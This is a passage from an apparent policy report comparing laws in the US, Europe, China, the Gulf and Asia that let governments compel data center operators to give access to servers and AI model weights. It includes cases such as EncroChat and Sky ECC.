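An American AI developer would not normally count as a foreign power or an agent of one, which is the main protection for its weights. The government would have a better case against a customer controlled by a foreign state. If that customer rented space on shared servers, a search aimed at it could still bring government agents close to other customers' data.

### Section 702 and the 2024 change

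Under Section 702 of FISA, the FISA court approves a yearly certification that sets out the rules, and the government then sends directives to companies without needing a separate court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. Agencies select them by identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers.

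Before 2024, a directive could go to telecommunications carriers, remote computing services and other companies with access to communications. Congress then added any service provider with "access to equipment" that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. The definition in the U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* excludes only dwellings, community facilities, restaurants and other food businesses, and public accommodation such as hotels. Congress made the change after the FISA courts ruled that an unnamed company fell outside the old definition. Press reports identified the company as a data center operator.

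The new wording appears to cover colocation companies, and probably remote-hands contractors too. It also covers any "officer, employee, custodian, or agent" of such a company ("custodian" was also added in 2024). Read literally, this would let the government address a directive to an individual technician, though it would have little reason to do so when it can compel the employer to cooperate.

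Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, a directive can require a provider to immediately supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition" and to protect the secrecy of the operation. The law does not mention installing equipment, but "facilities, or assistance" is broad enough to include rack space and a technician to connect a device. The government's own interpretation could be classified.

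Section 702 is a poor legal basis for copying an American developer's weights, because the government may not intentionally use it to target anyone in the United States or a U.S. person abroad. FISA's definition of a U.S. person includes most companies incorporated in the country. A model's users have less protection. If a target in Pakistan uses a chatbot on an American server, the government could try to collect the conversations from whoever has access to the equipment.

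A foreign developer that rents American servers is a harder case. FISA counts a company as a person, so a laboratory in Paris or Beijing could in principle be a target. It would have sent its weights to the server electronically, and American law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include data transfers. The government would also have to argue that the weights contain foreign intelligence information. That argument might be plausible for a model that a foreign military uses, but no public ruling has addressed it.

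A provider can challenge a directive in the FISA court. If a provider refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and the court can hold it in contempt if it still refuses. Most operators have little reason to fight, since the law provides for compensation and protects them from lawsuits over their help.

### What happened when Section 702 expired

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it to April 30, according to Mondaq, and then into June, but it lapsed on June 12. Collection continued because the law's transition rules keep existing orders, authorizations and directives in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, dates the court's latest approval to March 17, 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027.

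Yahoo refused to obey a directive in 2008, during a gap between Section 702's predecessor and Section 702, and the government won a court battle to make it comply (Fortune, 2026). McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that advocates on all sides expected new challenges to fail, although some lawmakers worried about losing intelligence while a case was pending.

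It is less clear whether the government can now send a directive to a data center operator that has never received one. The transition rules protect directives "issued" before the lapse, but they also preserve the yearly authorization under which the government issues them. An operator in that position would have a better argument against the directive than Yahoo had.

Congress could change who Section 702 covers. The Congressional Research Service lists H.R. 8035, which would extend the law without amendments, and S. 3893, which would narrow the definition of a provider and require a warrant to search for Americans' communications. In November, intelligence officials urged Congress to restore the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to do so before the newly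 elected Congress took over. *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026) set out the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to attaching it to other legislation. The annual defense bill was the likely choice, but as of November 18 nobody had settled whether it would include Section 702.

If Congress lets the current authorization expire, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target. It could still compel a landlord or operator to help, but only after showing probable cause.

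### What a national security letter can get

A national security letter is a demand for records that the FBI can send without a judge's approval. The Ritual engineer argues in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that someone with such a letter "will likely get everything via the cloud provider's legal team". The engineer adds that the government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

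The U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records* lets the FBI request a customer's name, address, length of service and telephone billing records. In 2007 the FBI asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether "subscriber information" also covered similar facts, such as a date of birth or social security number. The office concluded in November 2008 that it did not, because the four items in the law are a complete list and a provider may disclose nothing else under it.

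The phrase "electronic communication transactional records" in the law's first paragraph has caused some confusion, because it sounds much broader but is missing from the paragraph that lists what the FBI may request. The Office of Legal Counsel interpreted the phrase as extending the law to services other than telephones, but only for records equivalent to subscriber and billing information.

At an AI data center, a national security letter might reveal an account holder's name, address and length of service. It would not give the FBI model weights, users' conversations or the key that decrypts the files, or let an agent open a server. The FBI has to name a specific person, entity, telephone number or account, so it can't use one letter to ask about everyone in a building.

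The FBI can bar an operator from disclosing a national security letter if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or somebody's safety. The operator can still consult a lawyer and tell the people whose help it needs to comply. It can also ask a court to review the demand or the gag, but the U.S. Code requires the court to close hearings and seal documents where necessary to keep the request secret. Congress changed how courts review gags in 2015, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* notes that the same act lets recipients publish some information about how often they have had to comply.

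The engineer also suggests that a letter could compel Intel or AMD to disclose the signing keys of individual processors, but calls the idea speculative. A letter could not do this, because a signing key isn't a customer record. A search warrant or an individual FISA order would be more realistic, if the chipmaker still has the keys.

The engineer's broader concern is reasonable, because an order that goes through the operator's lawyers can be quieter than a break-in, and the customer may never hear of it. But the laws that could compel access to weights are those on warrants and FISA surveillance, which usually involve a judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Access to Phone Calling Activity and Related Records* also treats national security letters separately from the warrants and subpoenas that police use to obtain stored customer data.

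### Britain's equipment-interference warrants

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 openly regulates government hacking. A targeted equipment-interference warrant allows an agency to interfere with "any equipment" to obtain communications, data about the equipment or "any other information". Model weights clearly fall within that last category, whether or not they count as a communication. The warrant can cover equipment in a particular location, such as one data center. Under the official code of practice, agencies may interfere with equipment remotely or by physically handling it.

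For an intelligence agency, a minister issues the warrant and a senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, must approve it. The permitted grounds are national security, serious crime, and Britain's economic well-being where national security is also involved. A frontier model could plausibly fall under the national security or economic grounds.

Section 128 of the act requires a telecommunications operator to help carry out the warrant by taking every reasonably practicable step the agency tells it to take. The act defines "telecommunications operator" broadly enough to include cloud providers. The definition might not cover a company that only owns the building, but it probably covers one that runs the site's network. The agency can ask anyone else for help, but section 128 does not require them to give it.

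With a judicial commissioner's approval, a minister can use a technical capability notice to make an operator prepare for future warrants. The notice can require the operator to maintain particular facilities, change its own equipment, or be able to remove "electronic protection" that it, or somebody acting for it, has applied to data. The government still needs a warrant to take any data. But when a court decides whether a step to help with a warrant was reasonably practicable, it can assume that the operator has already done everything the notice required, so an operator that neglected the work can't plead that it has no means of helping.

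Both powers come with secrecy rules. An operator or employee who reveals an equipment-interference warrant without permission can face up to five years in prison, and the recipient of a notice may not disclose it unless the minister agrees. An operator can ask the minister to review a notice, and the minister takes advice from a judicial commissioner and a technical board. Under a 2024 amendment, the operator may not make changes during the review that would reduce its existing ability to help.

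A company can also go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers in February 2025, after press reports that the government had served it with a notice, and took the matter to the tribunal. In April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. The dispute concerned encryption that Apple had designed and sold, so the case would be only a partial guide for a data center operator whose customers encrypt their own files.

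### Australia's assistance and access law

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lists more kinds of company and work than any of the American laws. It applies to "designated communications providers", which include online services with users in Australia, software developers, component makers, and companies that install or maintain data-processing devices. The last group should include repair contractors and remote-hands staff as well as the operator.

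The law has three instruments:

- a technical assistance request, which is voluntary;
- a technical assistance notice, which compels a company to give help that it can already give;
- a technical capability notice, which compels it to build a new way of helping.

The kinds of help include installing, maintaining or using equipment, helping officials access a facility or device, removing electronic protection that the provider applied, and hiding an agency's covert actions. An agency could rely on this list to make a technician fit a device during a scheduled repair and record the visit as routine.

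An agency can't use a notice to avoid getting a warrant, so it would normally combine the notice with a computer access warrant. The warrant can allow officers to enter premises, copy data, temporarily remove a computer and conceal what they did. A separate assistance order can require someone who knows the system, such as an administrator, to help them access it.

A notice also may not make a provider build a "systemic weakness", which the act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into a device connected with a particular person. A tap on one customer's server looks selective and weakening every confidential virtual machine that a cloud company sells would look systemic, but many cases between these two are unclear.

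Unauthorized disclosure carries up to five years in prison. The government usually has to consult the company before a capability notice takes effect. The company can ask a technical expert and a retired judge to assess whether the notice would create a systemic weakness. Companies can also go to court, though the act excludes one of the usual routes for reviewing government decisions.

### France, Germany and Norway

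France relies more on officials doing the work themselves than on making operators do it. Under its internal security code, intelligence services can use technical devices to copy data stored in a computer system if no other legal method would get the information. They can also enter private premises to install a device. The prime minister authorizes each operation after an opinion from an independent commission. If the prime minister overrules the commission, the case goes to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

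French law allows this surveillance to defend and promote the country's major economic, industrial and scientific interests. This purpose is broader than Britain's economic ground, and it could cover a foreign developer's model in France. By contrast, German law bars the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, from intercepting foreign communications for competitive advantage.

In France, operators' duties to help the intelligence services are narrower than the services' own powers. Qualified staff of telecommunications companies must carry out the physical work for interceptions on their premises, but the code doesn't extend that rule to copying data from computers. Companies that provide encryption services must help decrypt material unless they can show that they're unable to. Anyone who takes part in an operation must keep it secret. In March 2025 the National Assembly rejected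 a proposal in a drug-trafficking bill that would have made encrypted messaging services give investigators access to messages.

German police can search a company that is not a suspect if they have grounds to think that evidence is there, and they can seize or copy it. Since 2021, a court has been able to forbid the company to tell the suspect. In serious cases, police can also secretly hack a suspect's computer, or someone else's if the suspect uses it. In June 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court found a formal flaw in this hacking power but left it in force until lawmakers corrected it.

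The German code of criminal procedure does not expressly let officers secretly enter premises to install spyware. The state of Berlin gave its own police that power in December 2025, for preventing serious dangers. German telecommunications companies must help the intelligence services divert a target's traffic so that the services can insert spyware, a more limited duty than opening a customer's server.

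Norway, where Nscale and Aker announced a large AI data center near Narvik in 2025, has a clearer rule about installing surveillance tools. A court can let police read data from a computer system that a suspect owns or is likely to use, and the police may break in to install the device or software they need unless the court decides otherwise. Norway's intelligence service can separately require communications providers to copy selected cross-border traffic for it. In January 2025, a new communications law began regulating data center operators, which must register and maintain adequate security, but it classifies them separately from communications providers.

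Since August 18, 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let a judge in one member country order a provider in another to produce stored data. Providers normally have ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover cloud services for which storage is a defining part of the product, and they define content broadly enough to include model weights. Investigators usually have to approach the customer first, but they can send the order directly to the cloud company if approaching the customer would harm the investigation. A provider has to hand over encrypted files but doesn't have to decrypt them, and the rules don't authorize anyone to install equipment. They apply in France and Germany but not in Norway.

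### Could a government make an operator attack its own TEE?

The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who described the purpose of confidential computing as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". If the developer holds the keys and the processor encrypts the memory, an operator that receives an ordinary order to copy data can hand over only encrypted data. The government would then have to ask the operator to do more, such as fit an interposer and change the system software.

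American courts have ruled on similar demands but have not decided whether an operator can be made to open its racks. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. The order made New York Telephone help the FBI install a device that recorded dialed numbers. The Court noted that the company was already closely involved and that helping would not be a heavy burden. In 2016 the FBI used the same act to seek an order making Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government withdrew after finding another way into the phone. A judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request a few weeks earlier.

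An order to install an interposer would resemble the one in the New York Telephone case, because the operator's own staff and equipment would do the work, but it would also resemble the one in Apple's case, because the operator would be defeating a protection it had sold to its customers. FISA's requirement to provide all necessary assistance might go further than the All Writs Act, and the FISA court could have ruled on this in secret, so the lack of a public decision is weak evidence about what the government believes it can do.

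In Britain, a court or tribunal would have to decide whether the attack was reasonably practicable. The low cost of the 2025 equipment helps the government argue that it was. It is less clear whether memory encryption counts as protection that the operator applied, because the operator switches it on but the processor holds the key. Encryption that a developer applies to its own files before uploading them seems to fall outside that part of the law.

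In Australia, whether an operator could be made to help might depend on what the device was for. A device that read one customer's memory would affect that customer's server, but one that extracted the processor's provisioning key would let whoever held the key forge attestations for any workload that relied on that processor, including another customer's. The act forbids help that is likely to expose the secure information of people who are not targets, so the operator could argue that it bars helping to extract the key. In France, Germany and Norway, officials would probably have to carry out the attack themselves, and it is just as unclear how much an operator would have to do beyond letting them in.

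A government might not need to open the operator's racks if it could force the operator to sign a false custody endorsement. These endorsements protect a developer because the operator vouches only for processors in its own buildings. If the operator had to endorse a processor in a government laboratory, officials could take their time extracting that processor's key, then use it to request the developer's decryption key. Apple argued in 2016 that making it write and sign code would violate its right to free speech, but the case ended before a court ruled on that argument.

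### The laws compared

| Law | Who has to comply? | Physical access or installation? | Stored weights? | Secret from the customer? | Can the operator challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US search warrant | Any operator or building owner | Officers can enter and seize, and sometimes install a device | Yes | If a judge agrees | Yes, in federal court |
| US individual FISA order | Providers, landlords, custodians and others | Yes | Only if the target is a foreign power or its agent | Yes | In the FISA court |
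| US Section 702 directive | Communications providers and those with access to equipment | "Facilities, or assistance"; the law doesn't mention installation | Not an American developer's; untested for a foreign one | Yes | In the FISA court |
| US national security letter | Communications providers | No | No | If the FBI certifies a risk | Yes, in federal court |
| British equipment-interference warrant | Telecommunications operators, broadly defined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal |
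| British technical capability notice | Telecommunications operators, broadly defined | Can require changes to equipment | Only with a warrant | Yes | Ministerial review, then the tribunal |
| Australian compulsory notices | Online services, component makers, equipment installers and others | Yes | Only with a warrant | Yes | In court; expert assessment for capability notices |
| French intelligence powers | Telecommunications companies, for interceptions | Yes, by officials | Yes | Yes | Through the commission and the Conseil d'État |
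| German police powers | Any operator, for searches | Open searches; secret entry under Berlin's police law | Yes | If a court agrees | Yes, in court |
| Norwegian police data reading | Officials do the work | Yes, including break-ins | Only on systems a suspect owns or uses | Yes | Limited, because police act in secret |
| EU production order | Cloud and communications providers | No | Yes, but no duty to decrypt | Often, during the investigation | On limited grounds |

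## What can governments demand in China, the Gulf and other host countries?

China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia all have laws that let officials demand help from companies that run servers or networks. An official or prosecutor often approves the demand, whereas many American and allied laws require a judge to approve it. China's laws impose the broadest duties as written, though lawyers disagree about how far those duties go. India's rules are the most explicit about hardware, requiring an operator to help an agency install the agency's own equipment. The Gulf laws omit much of what a developer would want to know.

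### China's duties to help

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep its secrets. A 2018 amendment left these duties in place. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require such help. Article 16 lets officers with the right documents enter restricted places and examine or take files and objects. Article 17 lets them requisition buildings and communications equipment and, if necessary, set up their own equipment. None of these articles mentions servers, but an agency could plausibly use these powers to open a rack.

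The demand could come from a civilian or a military agency. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* explains that military intelligence answers only to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

The Cybersecurity Law more specifically requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research center, defines network operators as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. That should include cloud companies and most colocation companies.

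The duty was Article 28 until January 2026 and is now Article 30. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reprints the amending decision, which did not change the duty. Article 70, in a translation hosted by NIAID, an American medical research agency, penalizes companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 500,000 yuan (about $74,000). By comparison, the amendment raised the maximum for the worst security failures at critical infrastructure to 10 million yuan. A large cloud company could easily pay the smaller fine but would probably worry more about its license and its relations with the government.

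China's Data Security Law of 2021 covers stored weights most clearly, since it defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. Organizations and individuals must cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. Officials must first follow "strict approval procedures", which the law doesn't describe.

China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, comes closest to authorizing a search of the hardware. Officers can inspect an organization's electronic equipment and facilities with approval from the head of a city-level state security office. Telecommunications, internet and delivery companies must help investigators, so the law could also affect a server in transit. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that the revision broadened the definition of espionage from state secrets and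 intelligence to any documents or data related to national security interests (NCSC, 2023).

None of these four laws expressly requires an operator to break encryption that its customer controls. China's 2015 Counterterrorism Law does require telecommunications and internet companies to help with decryption, but only to prevent and investigate terrorism.

An operator has few ways to object. The National Intelligence Law lets anyone report officers who exceed their powers, but Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, notes that companies may be able to complain only to the agencies themselves. The law has no procedure for pausing a demand during a review. A company can challenge a penalty under the Counter-Espionage Law in court, but by then the officers may already have searched its equipment.

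### How far does the intelligence law go?

Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security policy, argues that China's National Intelligence Law went beyond earlier defensive duties by requiring people to help with spying as well as guard against it. The law never defines "intelligence work", and Article 2 links that work to interests as broad as economic and social development. Anyone who obstructs intelligence officers can face up to 15 days' detention or criminal charges, but the law leaves unclear whether simply refusing to help counts as obstruction. On this reading, an agency could ask an operator for almost anything, including a copy of a model's weights.

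In 2024, Jeremy Daum, founder of the website China Law Translate, argued for a narrower reading of Article 7, which he doubts was ever meant to make people gather or share information. He considers Article 11 the best guide to what the agencies should collect. It concerns foreign-linked activities that endanger China's security or interests, so copying a company's trade secrets for commercial gain might fall outside it. Daum also points out that Article 7 has no penalty of its own, but the Cybersecurity Law separately imposes fines on server operators that refuse technical support.

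A May 2017 draft of China's National Intelligence Law listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final version refers only to organizations and citizens. Specialists disagree about what the change means. Tanner treats it as a concession, though perhaps one of little practical use to foreign companies. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a report by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, interprets "organizations" as a catch-all that includes every company established in China. Carlsson's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a brief from Sweden's National China Centre, agrees. This seems the more natural interpretation, since a company is an organization in ordinary language.

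The dispute became prominent because of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) describes the company's position that Chinese law doesn't let the government force telecommunications firms to install backdoors or listening devices. Huawei relied on an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm. Lester Ross, a lawyer at WilmerHale in Beijing, told the Financial Times that the argument was "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger issue of how Huawei had to cooperate with intelligence work.

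Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned whether the law firm Zhong Lun was independent, because its managing partner was also a deputy Communist Party secretary. Huawei had also promoted a review by another firm, Clifford Chance, as an independent legal opinion, but the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

For a server inside China, it may not matter much who is right about the limits of the law. Cohen, a scholar of Chinese law, writes in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* that the secret police can ignore any Chinese law when they want to. Carlsson also attributes the difficulty of refusing government demands to power and custom more than to any statute. The exact limits of the law matter more outside China, where a company can turn to other courts and governments.

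### Chinese owners, staff and suppliers abroad

A developer that avoids data centers in China can still depend on companies or people that Chinese agencies can pressure. Mannheimer Swartling concludes that China's intelligence law could apply to the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese company. Even if it doesn't, the parent company in China can give its subsidiary instructions and replace managers who refuse. A Chinese-owned operator in Europe or Southeast Asia could therefore receive a Chinese government demand as an ordinary instruction from headquarters.

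Mannheimer Swartling based its conclusion on an English version of the law and on international law, and did not interpret the law as a Chinese court would. Zhong Lun reached the opposite conclusion, that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad are outside the law's territorial jurisdiction. The host country may also make it a crime to obey such an instruction, which would give local managers a strong reason to refuse.

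The Cybersecurity Law's duty to help is narrower, because it applies to operating networks in mainland China. CSET's translator notes that this excludes Hong Kong and Macao, which have their own security laws. The Library of Congress (2026) describes an expanded power to penalize people abroad who harm China's cybersecurity. That power lets China punish suspected attackers but doesn't oblige a foreign data center to assist Chinese police.

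Mannheimer Swartling adds that the intelligence law could apply to Chinese citizens wherever they live. But citizenship is a poor guide to who might be pressured. Carlsson points out that agencies can use relatives or property in China to pressure people who aren't Chinese citizens. An operator that excluded all Chinese citizens would turn away many trustworthy technicians and still miss others under pressure.

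Staff in China may also administer servers elsewhere. The Data Protection Commission (2025), Ireland's privacy regulator, fined TikTok 530 million euros in a case about European users' data, which staff in China could access remotely. According to the regulator, TikTok maintained that the relevant Chinese laws did not apply to remote access. An AI operator with administrators in China would raise the same issue. Remote access alone would not let those administrators carry out the 2025 interposer attacks, which also require someone to fit a device to the server.

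Mannheimer Swartling reads the law as covering an American or Taiwanese supplier's factory in China, but not the parent company abroad. An agency could ask such a factory to alter a component or to reveal where a shipment is going. Revealing the destination may be easier to do and harder to detect, and the agency would learn which parts were bound for its target.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

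The United Arab Emirates regulates telecommunications under a 2003 law, and licensed operators must cooperate with the security authorities. The law is written for telecommunications networks, so it's unclear how much applies to a company that only houses AI servers. Under the criminal procedure law, prosecutors can order searches and seize evidence. They need approval from the attorney general, but not from a judge, to monitor communications.

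The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law mainly defines offenses, such as breaking into a computer system, and lets authorities order companies to remove or block online content. It doesn't set out a procedure for installing a device in a customer's server. The State Security Department, the domestic intelligence agency, operates under its own law and reports to the president. Published accounts of that law describe broad duties to protect the state, but not what the agency can demand from a data center or how an operator could object. The financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own commercial laws and courts, but federal criminal law still applies there.

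In Saudi Arabia, the head of the public prosecution can order the monitoring of communications for renewable ten-day periods. Each order must give reasons and relate to a crime already committed. The 2007 cybercrime law requires the telecommunications regulator to give security agencies technical support, but doesn't require the same of data center operators. The regulator still has leverage over operators, because cloud companies that control data centers in the kingdom must register with it.

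These Saudi laws don't specify whether officials can make an operator install a device or copy a model. They also include little detail on how the Presidency of State Security, the main domestic security agency, would make such a demand.

In April 2025, the Saudi regulator proposed an unusual limit on government demands. Its draft Global AI Hub Law would let some data centers in the kingdom operate under a foreign country's law, an arrangement often called a "data embassy". This could let a developer appeal to a foreign court, but Saudi police would still control the roads outside and Saudi companies might still employ the technicians.

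### India and Malaysia

India's Information Technology Act lets the central or a state government order access to information "generated, transmitted, received or stored in any computer resource", which plainly covers model weights. The permitted reasons include national security, public order and the investigation of any offense. The order goes to an intermediary, such as a cloud company, or to whoever is in charge of the computer. Anyone who refuses to help faces up to seven years in prison.

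The 2009 rules under the act are unusually specific about hardware. They require an operator to provide equipment and technical assistance, including help to install, maintain and remove an agency's own devices. An interposer could count as such a device, although no published ruling seems to have tested this. The operator has to decrypt data only if it applied the encryption or controls the key. If the developer keeps the key on its own server abroad, the operator cannot hand it over, but may still have to let the agency try to capture it.

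A senior home ministry official normally approves the order, and a committee of other senior officials reviews it afterwards. The order lasts up to 60 days and can be renewed up to a total of 180. The operator must keep it secret. The operator can challenge the order in a high court, but a customer would usually have to learn of the order before doing the same.

Malaysia hosts many new data centers, particularly in Johor. Its Communications and Multimedia Act requires licensed companies to help any authority that asks in writing, as far as reasonably necessary to enforce the law or preserve national security. Police conducting a search must be given access to computer data, including any passwords and decryption codes they need. Cloud services have needed a license since 2022, but a company that only rents out floor space may fall outside the duty to help authorities.

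A separate Malaysian law, the Security Offences (Special Measures) Act of 2012, lets the public prosecutor authorize police to enter premises and install a device to intercept communications. In urgent cases, a senior police officer can act without waiting for the prosecutor. The law covers security offenses such as terrorism. Because it is about communications, it fits users' conversations with a model better than the stored weights. An operator could ask the High Court to review an order.

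| Law | Who has to comply? | Physical access or installation? | Stored weights? | Secret from the customer? | Can the operator challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese National Intelligence Law | All organizations and citizens | Officials can enter and set up equipment | Probably | Yes | Complaints, with no procedure to pause a demand |
| Chinese Cybersecurity and Data Security Laws | Network operators; anyone asked for data | "Technical support", undefined | Yes | Not always specified | Mainly after a penalty |
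| Chinese Counter-Espionage Law | Any organization; duties for internet and delivery companies | Officials can inspect equipment | Yes | Yes, for state secrets | In court, after a penalty |
| Emirati published powers | Licensed operators; anyone subject to a search | Searches; installation unclear | Through seizure | Unclear | Unclear for state security demands |
| Saudi published powers | Anyone subject to a search; cloud companies must register | Searches; installation unclear | Through seizure | Unclear | Unclear for state security demands |
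| Indian Information Technology Act | Intermediaries and people in charge of computers | Yes, including an agency's equipment | Yes | Yes | In a high court |
| Malaysian communications and security laws | Licensed companies; premises owners | Yes, for intercepting communications | Through a search | Not always specified | In the High Court |

### Access without a written order

A government that owns, licenses or staffs an operator may not need any of these laws. An official could phone an executive, who would tell the site manager to admit two visitors, and the technician would receive an ordinary work ticket. Without a written order, the operator's lawyers would have nothing to contest, and the company would have nothing to count in its report on government requests. A contract that requires the operator to tell the developer about "legal demands" might not cover a phone call.

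In July 2009 Etisalat, a mobile operator majority-owned by the Emirati government, sent BlackBerry users what it described as a performance update. BlackBerry's Canadian maker, Research in Motion, said the update was surveillance software that it had not produced. Etisalat said the update fixed a problem with switching between networks. No government order became public, so it is unclear whether officials asked for the software. But the case shows that an operator can change its customers' equipment while presenting the change as routine maintenance.

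Licensing can also give a government influence over a foreign company. In 2010 the Emirati regulator threatened to suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and browsing services because the company managed their data abroad. It withdrew the threat shortly before the deadline, saying the services now complied with its rules, but did not explain what had changed. Saudi Arabia and India made similar threats that year. A foreign data center operator needs permits, electricity and staff visas, so a government could threaten it in several ways without mentioning its servers.

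Fear of losing customers may restrain a government that wants to sell computing abroad, much as it restrains a cloud company, but less so if customers cannot inspect the machines.

### Telling weak limits from actual access

A broad law shows what a government could demand, not what it has done. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a piece of evidence should change a developer's mind:

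new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the government uses its access ÷ chance if it doesn't)

A broadly worded security law is probably weaker evidence that a host government taps customers' servers than a device found in a server and traced to that government's security service. Invented figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose a developer starts with odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 percent, that the government taps servers. If 90 percent of governments that tap servers have such laws, and so do 60 percent of those that don't, finding the law multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability to 13 percent. If the chance of tracing a device to the security service is 2 percent where the government taps servers and 0.01 percent where it doesn't, that finding multiplies the original odds by 200 and raises the probability to 95 percent.

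The TikTok fine is among the weaker evidence because Ireland's regulator found only that TikTok had not adequately assessed how Chinese law and practice protected the data, not that Chinese officials had taken any. TikTok says it has never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data.

Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a data center in Guizhou to comply with China's Cybersecurity Law. The New York Times reported in 2021 that employees of a state-owned company physically managed the computers and that Apple kept the decryption keys in China. In the three years before the law took effect, Apple gave Chinese authorities no iCloud contents and challenged 42 requests. In the three years after, it handed over contents in nine cases and challenged three requests. These figures are good evidence that the government used its formal powers, but they would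 not include anything the state-owned company's staff might have taken without asking Apple.

Other strong evidence would include an internal agency document, a prosecution of an operator for refusing, and consistent accounts from several former technicians. Entry logs could also help if they showed visits to one customer's racks that matched no fault or work ticket, although an operator under pressure could falsify them.

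## Have governments actually tapped servers in commercial data centers?

Police in Europe have copied rented servers in commercial data centers and intercepted their traffic, with court orders and without the customers' knowledge. In the Sky ECC case, Dutch technicians found a way to copy a running server's memory, which is the closest known precedent for a state reading a model's weights in a rented rack. The confirmed targets were services that police accused of serving criminals. There is no public evidence that a government has defeated a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a large cloud or taken model weights in this way.

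### EncroChat

EncroChat sold modified Android phones with encrypted messaging. Its servers were virtual machines at the hosting company OVH's data center in Roubaix, France. According to *A.L. contre la France et E.J. contre la France* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024), a judge in Lille authorized investigators to copy the server's data in December 2018, and another copy was approved in October 2019. It is unclear whether the police or OVH's staff made the copies.

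In *The Case of Encrochat*, Albrecht, Park and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the operation from eight French warrants, court cases and network records. Most of the virtual machines had encrypted disks, but the copies also included unencrypted "Tang" servers, which help other machines unlock their disks. A password still protected part of this system, but Europol, the EU's police agency, helped recover it. The researchers found that a standard cracking program could guess the password in a hundredth of a second.

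The copies gave investigators details of resellers and 66,134 SIM cards, and 3,477 readable notes, many about drug deals. The investigators could not read the messages, so they developed spyware that the server would deliver to the phones. A judge approved this in January 2020. In March, the court barred OVH from interfering and then ordered it to redirect EncroChat's update traffic to police equipment. *The Latest EncroChat ruling from the French 'Supreme Court'*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row, explains that France's top court later accepted such redirection as a necessary part of the hack. Without it, the people running the server could have detected and stopped the hack.

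On April 1, 2020, the police put spyware into EncroChat's update servers. Computer Weekly's *Three years on EncroChat cryptophone hack nets 6500 arrests* reports that France's domestic intelligence agency supplied the spyware, and that it worked through a compromised load balancer (a machine that distributes traffic among servers) in Roubaix. The phones then sent the police readable copies of their messages. By May 26, the police had nearly 100 million messages and 1,136 gigabytes of data.

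Android normally rejects an app update that lacks the original developer's signature. The police may therefore have obtained EncroChat's signing key, but Albrecht and colleagues list this as an open question.

EncroChat found the spyware in May, after customers complained that they could not wipe their phones remotely. It sent out a fix, but the spyware returned almost immediately. On June 12 the company told customers to throw their phones away and estimated that the compromise had lasted about 30 minutes, when it had lasted ten weeks. The police had first copied the servers more than a year before that.

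### Copying the memory of a Sky ECC server

OVH also hosted the servers of Sky ECC, a similar service with about 170,000 users, at Roubaix. In late 2018 Belgium and the Netherlands each asked France to copy the servers. In June 2019 French police recorded traffic at the main server and its backup for three days, but most of it was encrypted.

Dutch technicians then developed a technique for copying the memory of one of the servers without taking it offline, according to *The future of data-driven investigations in light of the Sky ECC operation* (Oerlemans and Royer, 2023), which draws on Dutch court judgments. Investigators wanted the keys and passwords that would decrypt the connection between the phones and the servers. A running server has to hold such keys in memory in a form it can use, even if its disks are encrypted.

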